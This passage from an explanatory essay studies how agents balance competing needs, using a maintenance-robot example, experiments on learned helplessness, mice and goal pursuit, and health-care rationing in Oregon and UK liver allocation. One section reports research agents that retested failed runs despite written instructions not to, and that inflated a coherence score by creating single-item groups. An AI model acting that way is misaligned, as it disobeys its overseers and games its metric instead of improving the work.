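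Boureau and colleagues suggest that such passivity can follow from a sensible calculation. If the best action achieves no more than a random one, effort spent on choosing is wasted. The mistake is to apply that estimate to a new situation where actions do matter. Psi's competence level would lead to the same mistake, because it does not record which need went unmet, so failure to meet one need would discourage effort on others.

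In 1968, Seligman, Maier and James Geer treated helpless dogs by pulling them across the barrier on a leash until they began to cross by themselves. The dogs needed to experience the result of an action they would not have taken. A technician could do the same for the robot by pushing it onto the dock after the power returns. One successful hour would raise its estimated rate from 0.625 to about 10.3, enough to make it resume charging by itself.

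Maier and Seligman revised their explanation in 2016, after decades of research on the brain. They concluded that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn to overcome it by detecting that they have control. On this account, the helpless dogs had failed to learn that effort could work, rather than learning that it was useless. Under both the old and new explanations, animals get evidence of control by acting.

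### What another attempt costs

One remedy is to keep estimates optimistic, for example by never letting an estimated rate fall below 1 point an hour. The robot then returns to the dock at hour 6 and finds the power on. But the same minimum gives the broken mast an index of 100, higher than sorting's 70. Once its battery is full, the robot spends three hours out of every four at the mast and never sorts another sample. A minimum low enough to prevent this, such as 0.6, is too low to send the robot back to the dock.

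Many learning programs use optimism that fades. They give each option an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks with each attempt at that option and grows slowly with the time since the program started. Such a program tries a hopeless option less and less often, but it also takes longer to detect if the option starts to work after many failures.

Optimism can also discourage an agent from checking its estimates. An agent that chooses actions by expected prediction error expects disappointment when it overrates a goal, so it avoids information that would correct the estimate. Gershman compares this to people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. A robot that chose its actions this way and overrated its mast would put off a diagnostic test.

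A second remedy is to schedule retries. If the robot tries the dock again three hours after its fifth failure, it arrives at hour 8 with a deficit of 92 and recovers. If it waited five hours, the retry would come at hour 10, when the battery would already be flat. For a need that can become fatal, the wait has to be shorter than the time left.

For other needs, the interval is a trade-off. Suppose each retry costs $c$ in lost work, the obstacle has a small chance $p$ of clearing in any hour, and each hour of delay after it clears costs $L$. With a retry every $k$ hours, the average delay is $k/2$, so the cost per hour is about

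$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{pLk}{2},$$

which is lowest when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{pL}}.$$

For the mast, take $c = 70$, the value of an hour of sorting, and $L = 5000$, the loss from a contact deficit of 100. If a repair crew is likely to mend the mast about once in 10,000 hours, the robot should check roughly every 17 hours, or every 167 hours if a repair is a hundred times less likely. The square root makes the best interval fairly insensitive to errors in $p$, which is useful because the robot can hardly know $p$. The formula assumes that one hour is enough to find out whether effort works, but a real attempt on the joint takes ten hours.

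The robot could also double the wait after every failure. It would then retry about 13 times over 10,000 hours, compared with nearly 600 times at fixed intervals of 17 hours. But once the mast is repaired, the robot may take about as long to notice as the mast had been broken.

A retry is least risky when other needs are well met. Psi is already built to explore at such times, although Dörner and colleagues present this as a taste for adventure. Once the engine has learned reliable routes to water and oil, it never gets very thirsty or hungry, so each satisfaction is small and its competence level slowly sinks. It then leaves its usual routes to explore. It sometimes gets hurt, but it learns about other sources that it can use if the usual ones run dry. If competence falls very low, however, the engine tends to withdraw. The maintenance robot should likewise test doubtful docks while its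 battery is full.

The third remedy is to retry when something relevant changes. If the dock has a light that shows when it has power, the robot can return at hour 6 without wasting any attempts. It can leave the mast alone until a repair crew visits. This method wastes the least effort when it works, but the designer has to know what caused the failure and provide a sensor for it. If the cause was a dirty contact on the robot's plug, the light would have stayed on throughout and never triggered a retry. A slow schedule of retries is therefore a sensible backup. The list of failed interactions that Doornbos suggested for The Sims would need something similar, such as an expiry date for each entry.

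Forgetting also produces retries, but at bad times. Psi's memories fade, so it has to re-explore places it once knew. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, found a wasteful version of this in automated research agents, which are language models that edit a program, run an experiment and keep the changes that improve a score. The agent had written instructions not to retest long training runs of 100 epochs (passes through the data), which had already failed, but it tested them at least six times anyway. The agents tended to justify such repeats by saying that the context had changed. That can be a good reason to retry if the agent can name a change that bears on the earlier failure.

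### Research agents with targets they never met together

Chandran and colleagues ran two such systems for Amazon's book recommendations over twelve weeks, with more than 220 experiments in all. One of them sorted books into groups and subgroups. Its main score, coherence, measured how similar the books within a group were. The agent raised coherence by creating more groups, until many of the deeper ones held a single book. In response, the researchers limited the number of levels and added measures of whether the groups were usable.

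Three criteria remained: coherence, how well groups matched genres, and the typical size of a group. In more than 150 experiments across 15 runs, the agent never met all three at once or checked whether that was possible. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation and attribute it to the agent treating the metric as a fact instead of a design choice. The agent could not change the criteria, so part of the limitation was deliberate.

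None of the estimates described so far would reliably have detected the problem, because each one measures a single need. Suppose two deficits are linked, so that an hour of work takes 10 points off one and adds 10 to the other. If both start at 40, the agent moves them to 30 and 50, then back to 40 and 40, and so on. Both needs appear to respond well to effort, because each hour of work takes 10 points off its target, but the total stays at 80. To detect this, the agent has to subtract the harm to other needs from each action's index. At 40 and 40, that gives $40 \times 10 - 40 \times 10 = 0$.

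The other system, which tried to place each book near others that the same customer might buy next, had a trigger for lack of progress. If its best score had not improved by more than 8% over five experiments, a second language model reviewed the history and suggested a new direction. A window of three experiments had reacted to noise, and one of eight had reacted too late. After one such suggestion, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. There was no controlled comparison, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that further experiments alone might account for some of the gains. The trigger could also lead only to a change of method, not to a proposal to drop a target.

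Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the three criteria was structural, meaning that tuning could not remove it. Repeated failure is good evidence for this, but only for the designs the agent tried. When a researcher changed the data that the system used to describe books, the best coherence rose from 0.633 to 0.735, so at least one apparent ceiling had depended on the inputs. The three criteria still conflicted, and the researcher then stopped trying to make the model satisfy all three and designed a separate processing step to run after it.

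## Needs that take long, uninterrupted work

The robot's worn joint improves only in the tenth hour of repair, so this need's rate of reduction depends on how far ahead the robot looks (its *planning horizon*). The horizon determines whether the robot starts the repair and whether it then finishes.

### Three ways to score the same repair

Suppose the robot ranks its needs every hour by deficit times rate and, in a tie, continues its current task. If it looks only one hour ahead, the joint scores zero, the same as the broken mast, because an hour of work would leave the deficit at 80. The joint would score 80 × 80 = 6400 after nine hours of repair, but the robot keeps charging and cleaning and never starts the repair.

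With the average rate of 8 points an hour used earlier, the joint's index is fixed at 640, and the robot starts the repair in its fourth hour. After three hours of repair, the index is 750 for dust and 720 for charge, so the robot breaks off to clean. It soon settles into a six-hour loop, with four hours of repair, one of cleaning and one of charging. It loses its repair progress at every break, so it never finishes and wastes four hours in every six, as the worst-first robot did at the mast. If it could resume the repair where it left off, it would finish after hour 17.

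The third method divides the 80 points by the hours of work remaining. After one hour of repair the rate is 80/9 and after two it is 80/8, so the index rises as the work proceeds.

| Hours elapsed | Charge deficit | Dust deficit | Charge index | Dust index | Joint index | What the robot serves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 1200 | 750 | 640 | charge |
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 800 | 875 | 640 | dust |
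| 2 | 44 | 10 | 880 | 100 | 640 | charge |
| 3 | 24 | 15 | 480 | 225 | 640 | joint |
| 4 | 28 | 20 | 560 | 400 | 711 | joint |
| 5 | 32 | 25 | 640 | 625 | 800 | joint |
| 6 | 36 | 30 | 720 | 750 | 914 | joint |
| 7 | 40 | 35 | 800 | 875 | 1067 | joint |
| 8 | 44 | 40 | 880 | 1000 | 1280 | joint |
| 9 | 48 | 45 | 960 | 1125 | 1600 | joint |
| 10 | 52 | 50 | 1040 | 1250 | 2133 | joint |
| 11 | 56 | 55 | 1120 | 1375 | 3200 | joint |
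| 12 | 60 | 60 | 1200 | 1500 | 6400 | joint |
| 13 | 64 | 65 | 1280 | 1625 | 0 | dust |

The repair ends after hour 13, with dust at 65 and charge at 64. Both are high, but the robot can now bring them down.

This method doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes the repair. In the first few hours of work, the joint's index rises more slowly than the dust index. If the dust deficit had been 23 instead of 15 when the repair began, the robot would have switched to cleaning after two hours, when the dust index would have been 825 and the joint's 800. Before starting a long job, a robot should therefore reduce its other needs enough that they can wait until the job is done.

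A horizon just long enough to include the repair gives the wrong answer about whether it is worth doing. Under the squared cost, $x^2/2$, the robot in the table has a total cost of about 4,160 at hour 13, compared with 3,210 for a robot that spends the same hours only charging and cleaning, because the neglected battery and dust outweigh the mended joint. An hour later, the robot that did the repair has a slightly lower cost. If the costs of every hour are added up, it doesn't have the lower total until hour 22, 19 hours after the repair began. Discounting later costs has a similar effect to shortening the horizon.

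### The cost of changing jobs

Even when a robot can safely interrupt its work, changing jobs often takes time. Suppose the cleaning station is an hour's drive from the charging dock. The robot is at the station with a dust deficit of 47 and a charge deficit of 60. Charging ranks first, 1200 to 1175, so the robot drives to the dock. By the time it arrives, dust ranks first, 1300 to 1280, so it drives back. Two hours after leaving the station, it has returned without cleaning or charging, and both deficits have grown. Animal behaviour researchers call this *dithering*.

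The robot dithers because its rate for charging leaves out the time spent driving to the dock. An hour of driving followed by an hour of charging removes at most 20 points, so the index for charging from the station is no more than 600. With that correction, the robot cleans for an hour, then drives to the dock and stays there to charge. Measuring the rates correctly therefore produces some persistence without any special preference for the current job.

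Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, looked for a simpler mechanism that animals might use. Their simulated animal has a food deficit and a water deficit, and it always moves towards whichever need has the stronger motivation. Each motivation $v$ changes with its own deficit $x$ and with the rival motivation:

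$$\dot v_1 = c_1 \dot x_1 + c_2 x_1 + c_3 v_1 + c_4 v_2.$$

A dot marks a rate of change. Setting $c_1$ below 1 adds positive feedback, so eating temporarily strengthens the motivation to eat. A negative $c_3$ makes the motivation decay, and a negative $c_4$ produces *cross-inhibition*, in which each motivation suppresses the other.

The animal can't reduce either deficit while it travels between food and water. Each run stops at a random moment, and the animal then incurs a penalty of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Without travel time, the best strategy is to reduce the larger deficit until the two are equal, then reduce both equally. Food and water reduce their deficits at the same rate in this model, so worst-first and the priority index give the same ranking.

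When travel took time, the lowest penalties always came from cross-inhibition stronger than the decay, even when Marshall and colleagues varied the travel time and the chance of interruption tenfold each. With inhibition this strong, the stronger motivation pushes its rival further down, so the animal stays longer at each place and makes fewer trips. Such settings came within 3% of the best penalty found, while the best and worst settings differed by more than 12% on average. They did not work out the best possible strategy, and in their model, unlike in the robot, deficits do not grow while the animal is busy elsewhere.

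Cross-inhibition can also cause fixation. If the water source ran dry, the animal's thirst would stay high and keep suppressing its hunger, because nothing in the equation measures whether drinking is working. With cross-inhibition twice as strong as the decay, the animal would leave only if its food deficit became more than double its water deficit.

### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

In one experiment, mice persisted with one need even when switching to another took almost no effort. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Stanford University deprived mice of food and water and placed each one, with its head held still, within reach of two spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. When a certain odour signalled that a reward was available, the mouse's first lick decided which one it got.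 Each mouse made hundreds of choices before it was sated.

Over 22 sessions, the 15 mice made long runs of the same choice and then suddenly switched. If they had followed worst-first, they would have served the greater need until the two were equal and then alternated regularly. They also did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, or choose at random. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time, and the last choice predicted the next one better than the sizes of the needs did. Still, a mouse became less likely to repeat a choice as the opposite need grew relatively larger.

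The run lengths fitted a process with a constant chance of about 6% of switching at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. To test this randomness, Richman and colleagues used light to activate thirst neurons in hungry mice for ten seconds at a time. The same stimulation made a mouse switch to water only some of the time. The test included only two hungry mice. In Stanford University's *Survival drives*, an account of the research for general readers, co-author Liqun Luo explains that random switching lets the mice meet both needs in the long run.

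Recordings suggested that the persistence comes from a lasting brain state. About a fifth of the recorded neurons carried information about the mouse's next choice before the odour appeared. Richman and colleagues model this state as a particle that jitters in a landscape of valleys. The mouse's needs shape the valleys, and the particle stays in one until a series of random jolts moves it into another.

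Random switching would limit a robot's fixation but also interrupt useful work. If the robot had a 6% chance of leaving its current job each hour, it would give up on the broken mast after about 16 hours on average, without having to estimate whether the work was succeeding. However, it would complete ten unbroken hours on the joint in only about 57% of attempts. A lower chance of switching would help it finish the joint but also keep it at the mast longer.

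### People with two goals and a deadline

Psychologists have studied a related problem in people, who can estimate how much time a job still needs. In *What to Do?*, Schmidt and DeShon (2007) asked participants to draw up class schedules for students at two fictional colleges. Participants could work on only one schedule at a time, and new students kept joining both queues. They generally worked for the college with more students waiting, as a worst-first agent would, but shifted to the college with fewer as the deadline approached. When only one goal carried a reward, progress on that goal largely determined how people spent their time.

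Schmidt and Dolis later attributed the shift to people's expectations of success. People often favoured the goal that was further behind while they believed they could reach both, and turned to the one closer to completion when they no longer believed that.

The *multiple-goal pursuit model*, which Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt published in 2010, puts this into a formula. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, describe a later version in which a person works on the goal with the highest expected utility,

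$$U = V \times E, \qquad V = \kappa d, \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(TA - TR)}}.$$

The distance to the goal is $d$, and the goal's importance is $\kappa$. $TA$ is the time available. $TR$ is the time required, which equals $d$ multiplied by the time a person expects each unit of progress to take. The expectancy $E$ is the person's estimate of the chance of success. It equals one half when $TA$ equals $TR$, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply it changes around that point.

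Suppose one goal needs ten hours of work and another needs four, with $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1. With 20 hours left, either goal seems likely to be finished in time. The utilities are about 10 and 4, so the person works on the ten-hour goal. If neither goal has progressed, the person switches to the four-hour goal when about 9.6 hours remain. With eight hours left, the ten-hour goal's utility is only about 1.2, and the four-hour goal's is still about 3.9. Each expectancy assumes that the person could spend all the remaining time on that goal, although the two goals compete for the same hours.

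Whether the switch is sensible depends on what a half-finished job is worth. A robot that halves its dust deficit is better off, but half a schedule may be worth nothing. *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals* (Ballard, Yeo and colleagues, 2016) compared people's choices with the best possible ones in a game with all-or-nothing goals. In each round, a player favoured one of two goals, with an 80% chance of progress on that goal and a 20% chance on the other. The researchers calculated the best choices using dynamic programming, working backwards from the last round.

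In a small case with the same chances, where one goal is one point short and the other is two points short, the best choice changes with the time left.

| Rounds left | Goals reached on average if the player favours the nearer goal now | Goals reached on average if the player favours the further goal now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 1.65 |

With one round left, the worse-placed goal is out of reach, so effort on it is wasted. With three, the player has time for both goals and should start with the one that needs more work. The shift that Schmidt and DeShon observed can therefore be the best policy, although people do not always time it well. The 20 participants in the 2016 experiment favoured the worse-placed goal too rarely when trying to gain points (about 45% of the time) and too often when trying to avoid losing them (about 65%).

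These experiments gave both goals the same deadline, but Ballard, Vancouver and Neal varied the deadlines in a farming game. Players could water only one of two crops each week, and each crop had to reach a target height by the end of its own season. The original model predicts that a shorter deadline makes a goal less attractive, because success becomes less likely. Across four experiments with 178 people, players generally favoured the crop with the shorter deadline, unless it had become too hard to save. In the third experiment, among crops with short deadlines, players gave most attention to those under moderate time pressure and less to crops that were nearly safe or nearly hopeless.

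The version of the model that fitted best replaces distance with time pressure and discounts later deadlines:

$$U = \frac{\kappa\,(TR/TA)\,E}{1 + \Gamma\,TA},$$

where $\Gamma$ sets how strongly a person discounts. It gave the best account of 123 of the 178 players, against 15 for the original. The factor $E$ lowers the priority of goals that the player can no longer reach, much as a rate of zero removes the mast from the robot's ranking.

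Newer tests support the role of required pace, but they don't support any single formula. In *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making*, Ballard, Neal and colleagues (2022) analysed three experiments and data from professional basketball. People responded more to the distance left and the rate of progress they needed than to the time left. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* (Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues, 2026), participants had eight trials to reach a goal by squeezing a hand grip, and they lost all the coins they had collected in those trials if they fell short. A model based on work left divided by trials left predicted their choices better than one that treated progress or time as separate factors. The same people avoided effort when they had no goal but chose it under pressure,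 even for fewer coins. The task had only one goal, so it tests how hard people work under a deadline, not how they divide their time.

### When the end keeps receding

People also tend to stay with a job too long, especially near the end. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) gave 30 people a game with the same structure as the joint repair. Players filled a net with one kind of seafood over several turns and earned a reward only when it was full. Switching to another kind emptied the net. The amounts on offer changed from turn to turn, so abandoning a half-full net was sometimes the better choice.

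A good player becomes more reluctant to switch as the net fills, because less work remains. Holton and colleagues allowed for this by comparing people with a program that simulated future offers and chose the kind likely to fill the net fastest. People persisted more than the program, increasingly so as they neared completion. They also became less responsive to good alternatives and, to a smaller extent, to a collapse in what they were already collecting. In a separate group of 26 patients with brain damage, those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, persisted less and did better at the game. Holton (2024) argues in *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit* that strong commitment can still be useful in many natural settings, because constant re-evaluation takes effort and distracts from the work.

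The robot's hours-left method does not count the hours already spent, so it avoids one common reason for persisting too long. But it depends on an accurate estimate of the hours left. Suppose the joint is more worn than the robot expects, and from hour 11 onwards the estimate stays at two hours and the joint's index at 3200. Even at total failure, charge can reach only 2000 and dust only 2500, so nothing can interrupt the repair. This is another case of fixation, in which the robot keeps working on a need that had looked almost met until the battery goes flat at hour 22, with the estimate still at two hours.

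Queueing theory supports choosing the job with the fewest hours left when the scheduler knows exactly how long each job will take. *Optimal Scheduling and Exact Response Time Analysis for Multistage Jobs* (Scully, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2018) notes that this policy minimises the average time to completion. When the scheduler knows only the distribution of job lengths, the best policy is Gittins, which uses the time already spent on a job as evidence about how soon it will finish.

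That evidence can favor either continuing or stopping. Suppose nine joints in ten need ten hours of work and the tenth needs a hundred. Before the repair starts, the robot has a 90% chance of gaining 80 points within ten hours, for an index of 576. After nine hours, it has a 90% chance of gaining them in the next hour, and the index is 5760. If the joint is still worn after the tenth hour, it must be one that needs a hundred hours, so 90 remain. The index drops to about 71, and the robot leaves for the dock. If instead a repair had the same 10% chance of finishing in every hour, the index would stay at 640, and the hours already worked would give no reason to continue.

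A designer who doesn't know the distribution can set a limit before work starts. If the charge deficit is 24 when the repair starts, the battery lasts 19 hours. The robot can therefore let the ten-hour job overrun by several hours, as long as it stops with enough charge to reach the dock.

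## Severe needs that are expensive to relieve: the record in health care

Health services never have enough money, staff or donated organs to treat everyone fully, so they must decide whom to treat next. Some have ranked patients by severity of illness, and others have ranked patients or treatments by expected benefit. Their experience shows which needs each rule neglects.

The same arithmetic applies to a single agent's drives, because resources spent on one need are no longer available for another, and some needs respond to them better than others. The ethics applies only in part, because patients are separate people, and someone who dies on a waiting list gains nothing from another patient's recovery. A robot's drives all belong to the same robot, so a gain in charge can make up for a worn joint, and neglecting the joint is a mistake only if the robot does worse as a result. That is no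 longer true if the drives stand for different people, as they might in a robot that looks after several care home residents.

### A need that could absorb everything

Rawls held that a just society allows inequalities only if they improve the position of its worst-off members. Under this principle, known as maximin, any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to someone better off, as long as the loss doesn't push that person below the worst-off. Arrow (1973) pointed out in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that there could easily be medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt them.

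This problem is harder to fix than a mast that can't be repaired. If work on the mast has no effect, the robot can use *leximin*, a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst need, then the one after that. Every action leaves contact at 100 and the joint at 80, so the robot compares the third-largest deficit. That is 40 if it charges and 64 if it doesn't, so it charges. But if an hour at the mast reduces the contact deficit by 0.01 points, there is no tie, and the robot goes back to the mast and stays until another deficit is about to overtake contact's.

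Rawls replied that such cases would not occur in practice. He assumed that societies are "close-knit", meaning that when the better-off gain, the worst-off gain too. Arrow found this plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He added that if everyone's fortunes did rise together, maximin would recommend the same policies as maximising total well-being. The robot's needs are not close-knit, because each hour it spends at the mast worsens its charge and dust deficits.

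Rawls also meant his principles for choosing social institutions, as Arrow notes, not for deciding each allocation separately. That may protect his theory, but not the worst-first rule, which the agent uses to make a separate decision every hour.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, also argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He and Rawls both imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. With $n$ members and an equal chance of being any of them, a person's expected utility is

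$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{n},$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of member $i$. This is largest when total utility is largest, so Harsanyi concluded that such people would maximise the total. Rawls thought they would be more cautious, because a whole life is at stake and they have no reliable probabilities. For the robot, the case for adding up is stronger than for a society, because the robot has all of its needs and isn't gambling on which one it will turn out to be.

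### The case against ranking by benefit alone

A health service can avoid spending without limit on one need by funding whatever adds the most health per pound, but some would object that the severity of a patient's need should also count. Suppose the same treatment would add one healthy year for a patient close to death or for one who is mildly ill. Ranking by benefit per pound gives them equal priority, but many people would treat the sicker patient first.

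In 1986 the ethicist Albert Jonsen named the strongest form of this response the *rule of rescue*. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* explains that he had seen decision-makers accept efficiency arguments about treatments that improve life, but not about treatments that save it. Jonsen had doubts about the rule. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes his remark that the duty to rescue seems to grow into a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

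Ranking by benefit per pound can also give severely ill people a second disadvantage, low priority, because their illness is expensive to treat. *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines*, a survey of 3,080 Australian adults, found that people cared less about getting the most health from the budget than about providing for patients who cost more to treat. A survey can't settle what is fair, but this one helps explain why public health services rarely rank by cost-effectiveness alone. *Prioritising, Ranking and Resource Implementation* finds that countries that set priorities by explicit principles list human dignity and solidarity with those in need alongside cost-effectiveness.

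The *priority view*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in a 1991 lecture, is a middle position. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that the size of the benefit matters too. If person $i$ has well-being $w_i$, the best outcome is the one with the largest

$$\sum_i g(w_i),$$

where $g$ rises with well-being but ever more slowly. In terms of deficits, this means choosing the lowest total cost on a curve that gets steeper, so the robot's priority index is the priority view applied to drives.

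Suppose patient A has a deficit of 90 and patient B a deficit of 40, their treatments cost the same, and the hospital can afford only one. The last column uses the squared penalty, $x^2/2$.

| Points removed if the hospital treats A | Points removed if it treats B | Choice by largest benefit | Choice by worst-off first | Choice under the priority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | B | A | A (850 against 750) |
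| 1 | 30 | B | A | B (750 against 89.5) |

Under the priority view, A comes first if the treatment removes more than about 8.8 points, so a point for A counts roughly 3.4 times as much as a point for B. The view doesn't determine how steep the curve should be, and a steep enough curve brings back the problem of the bottomless need. It also only partly answers the complaint about losing twice, because A gets nothing in the second row.

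### Oregon's first list

In the early 1990s Oregon tried ranking treatments by benefit per dollar. *Priority setting in health care* describes the state's plan to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line, up from a limit of 58% of that line. To pay for this, the state would rank pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness and cover only as many as the budget allowed. The commission in charge sponsored eleven public hearings, forty-seven town meetings and a telephone survey. It used the results to develop its version of the Quality of Well-Being Scale, which assigns a number to each state of health.

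A cost-effectiveness score is a treatment's cost divided by the health it adds, which is the improvement in quality of life multiplied by the years it lasts. Ranking treatments by this score can put a minor treatment above a life-saving one.

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life (0 to 1) | Years it lasts | Cost per year of full health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental repair | $50 | 0.1 | 5 | $100 |
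| Emergency operation | $5,000 | 1.0 | 40 | $125 |

The operation does 80 times as much good for its patient as the dental repair does, but it costs 100 times as much, so the repair ranks higher. Oregon's first list, in 1990, contained several such results. In a well-known example, which David Hadorn analysed in 1991, capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill.

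After a public outcry, the state abandoned the method and sorted treatments into broad categories, with those that prevent death and restore full health at the top. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* describes a substantial reordering in favour of potentially life-saving treatments, such as removing an inflamed appendix.

In the invented example, $5,000 buys either one operation, which adds 40 years of full health, or a hundred dental repairs, which together add 50. People objected to the implication that a hundred small benefits outweigh one person's life, not to the division itself.

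The priority view makes such results less likely. With the squared cost, the operation takes its patient's deficit from 100 to 0 for 40 years, which is worth 200,000. A hundred dental repairs, which cost the same money, each take a deficit from 10 to 0 for five years and are worth 25,000 in total, so the operation now ranks well above them. Still, 800 dental repairs would equal the operation, so someone who thinks that no number of dental repairs can outweigh a life will reject the priority view too.

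Adding up small benefits is less objectionable for a single robot than for a group of patients, since the robot receives all of them. But recharging can be the robot's equivalent of a life-saving treatment, because a flat battery ends all work on every other need. The designer should include that lost work in the cost curve for charge. The contact deficit is just as large on the scale, but the robot can keep working without radio contact.

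Oregon never used its list based on benefit per dollar, so we know how the public received it but not how it would have worked in practice. *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* summarises later research by Oberlander and colleagues, who found no widespread rationing in Oregon and no savings from the revised lists. No other state had copied the model.

### Giving livers to the sickest patients

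Donated livers are scarce even where health care is well funded. Many countries give them to the sickest patients first, using the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that combines three blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying without a transplant.

Ranking by urgency can save lives. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that mortality on one European centre's waiting list fell from 18% in the year before it adopted MELD to 10% in the year after. Across Eurotransplant, a group of countries that share organs, one-year mortality on the list fell from 20% in 2002–2005 to 10% in 2007.

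After Germany adopted MELD in 2006, overall survival after liver transplants fell. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports that the average score of patients receiving a liver through regular allocation rose from 25 to 34. Patients with scores above 30 survive less well after a transplant. When livers are scarce and the sickest patients come first, other patients may have to become very ill before they get one, much as the worst-first robot's charge and dust deficits had to climb to about 90.

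MELD scores also fail to reflect some needs. Patients with liver cancer often have fairly good blood tests while the tumour grows, so many systems give them extra "exception points". In *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Pouramin, Allen and colleagues (2024) describe the worry that these points give cancer patients too much priority and leave others to die waiting. The remedy in the title ties cancer patients' scores to the median score of patients receiving transplants, minus three points.

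### The UK's transplant benefit score

In March 2018 the United Kingdom introduced a national ranking by expected benefit for allocating donor livers. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that, before the change, livers not needed by the highest-priority groups went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, which chose the patient. The new ranking therefore did not replace a national ranking by urgency.

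To design the new scheme, researchers simulated allocation by need, by expected survival after the transplant, and by how much the transplant would extend survival. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by this gain reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The calculation looks five years ahead, so in outline the score is

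$$B = \int_0^5 \big[S_1(t) - S_0(t)\big]\,dt,$$

where $S_1(t)$ is the chance that the patient is alive after $t$ years with the transplant and $S_0(t)$ is the chance without it. The integral adds up the extra chance of being alive and gives the answer in years.

A patient who would die soon with or without the liver scores close to zero, as the broken mast does in the robot's ranking. So does a patient who would live for five years without it. The score also depends on the donor, so it is different for each liver, as the British Liver Trust explains.

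Cutting the calculation off at five years can reverse a ranking. The figures in this example are invented and treat each prediction as certain.

| Patient's age | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with a transplant | Full gain in years | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 2 |
| 65 | 1.5 | 12 | 10.5 | 3.5 |

The younger patient would gain far more life but ranks lower, because the score doesn't count survival beyond the fifth year. If every transplant recipient lived for at least five years, the score would equal five minus expected survival without a transplant, and so would rank patients purely by urgency. The robot made a related mistake when it looked only one hour ahead and missed the benefit of repairing its joint.

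Patient groups have criticised the scheme for this reason. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, argues that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. The scheme used this limit because longer-term data did not exist when it began. The statement also quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the algorithm predicts more benefit as age increases. Some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would have scored higher than many younger patients with severe disease.

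The scheme also had an unintended effect on patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a form of liver cancer. The service adjusted the algorithm to correct this, according to the statement, which also raises the question of whether the adjustment worked.

Another complaint is that the score counts only survival. Some liver diseases cause constant itching or exhaustion for years without an immediate risk of death. One patient in the statement waited more than three years and became too ill to work. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had made a plan to end their life. A longer horizon would not help these patients unless the score also counted quality of life before and after the transplant.

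### What happened to deaths on the waiting list

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change was meant to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths among people waiting. The organisation's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compares groups of adults who joined the list before and after the change, excluding the most urgent cases. The figures are the lowest and highest percentages among the yearly groups.

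| Died waiting or left the list because their condition got worse | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

Some groups did better than any earlier group, but others did no better. In their joint statement, the patient organisations credit the scheme with fewer deaths, which fits the best years but not all of them. A comparison over time can't isolate the effect of the score, particularly because the pandemic interrupted the scheme for several months. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

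The score also controls only some offers. In the first ninety months, 35% of offers were to named patients. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, for example, still went to individual centres, which could give them to patients with low scores. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls this a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties.

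NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, a factor it had used for patients without cancer. A formal review followed. PSC Support's response to a draft, dated September 2025, describes its main recommendations:

- a score based on need that could include quality of life
- no use of age as an unadjusted factor
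- exception points for certain diagnoses
- a way for patients to appeal against their priority

The response also complains that changes agreed earlier had still not been implemented after more than five years. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used transplant benefit. The UK therefore appears to be moving back towards ranking by need, but with a wider measure of need than the risk of death.

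### Severity weights

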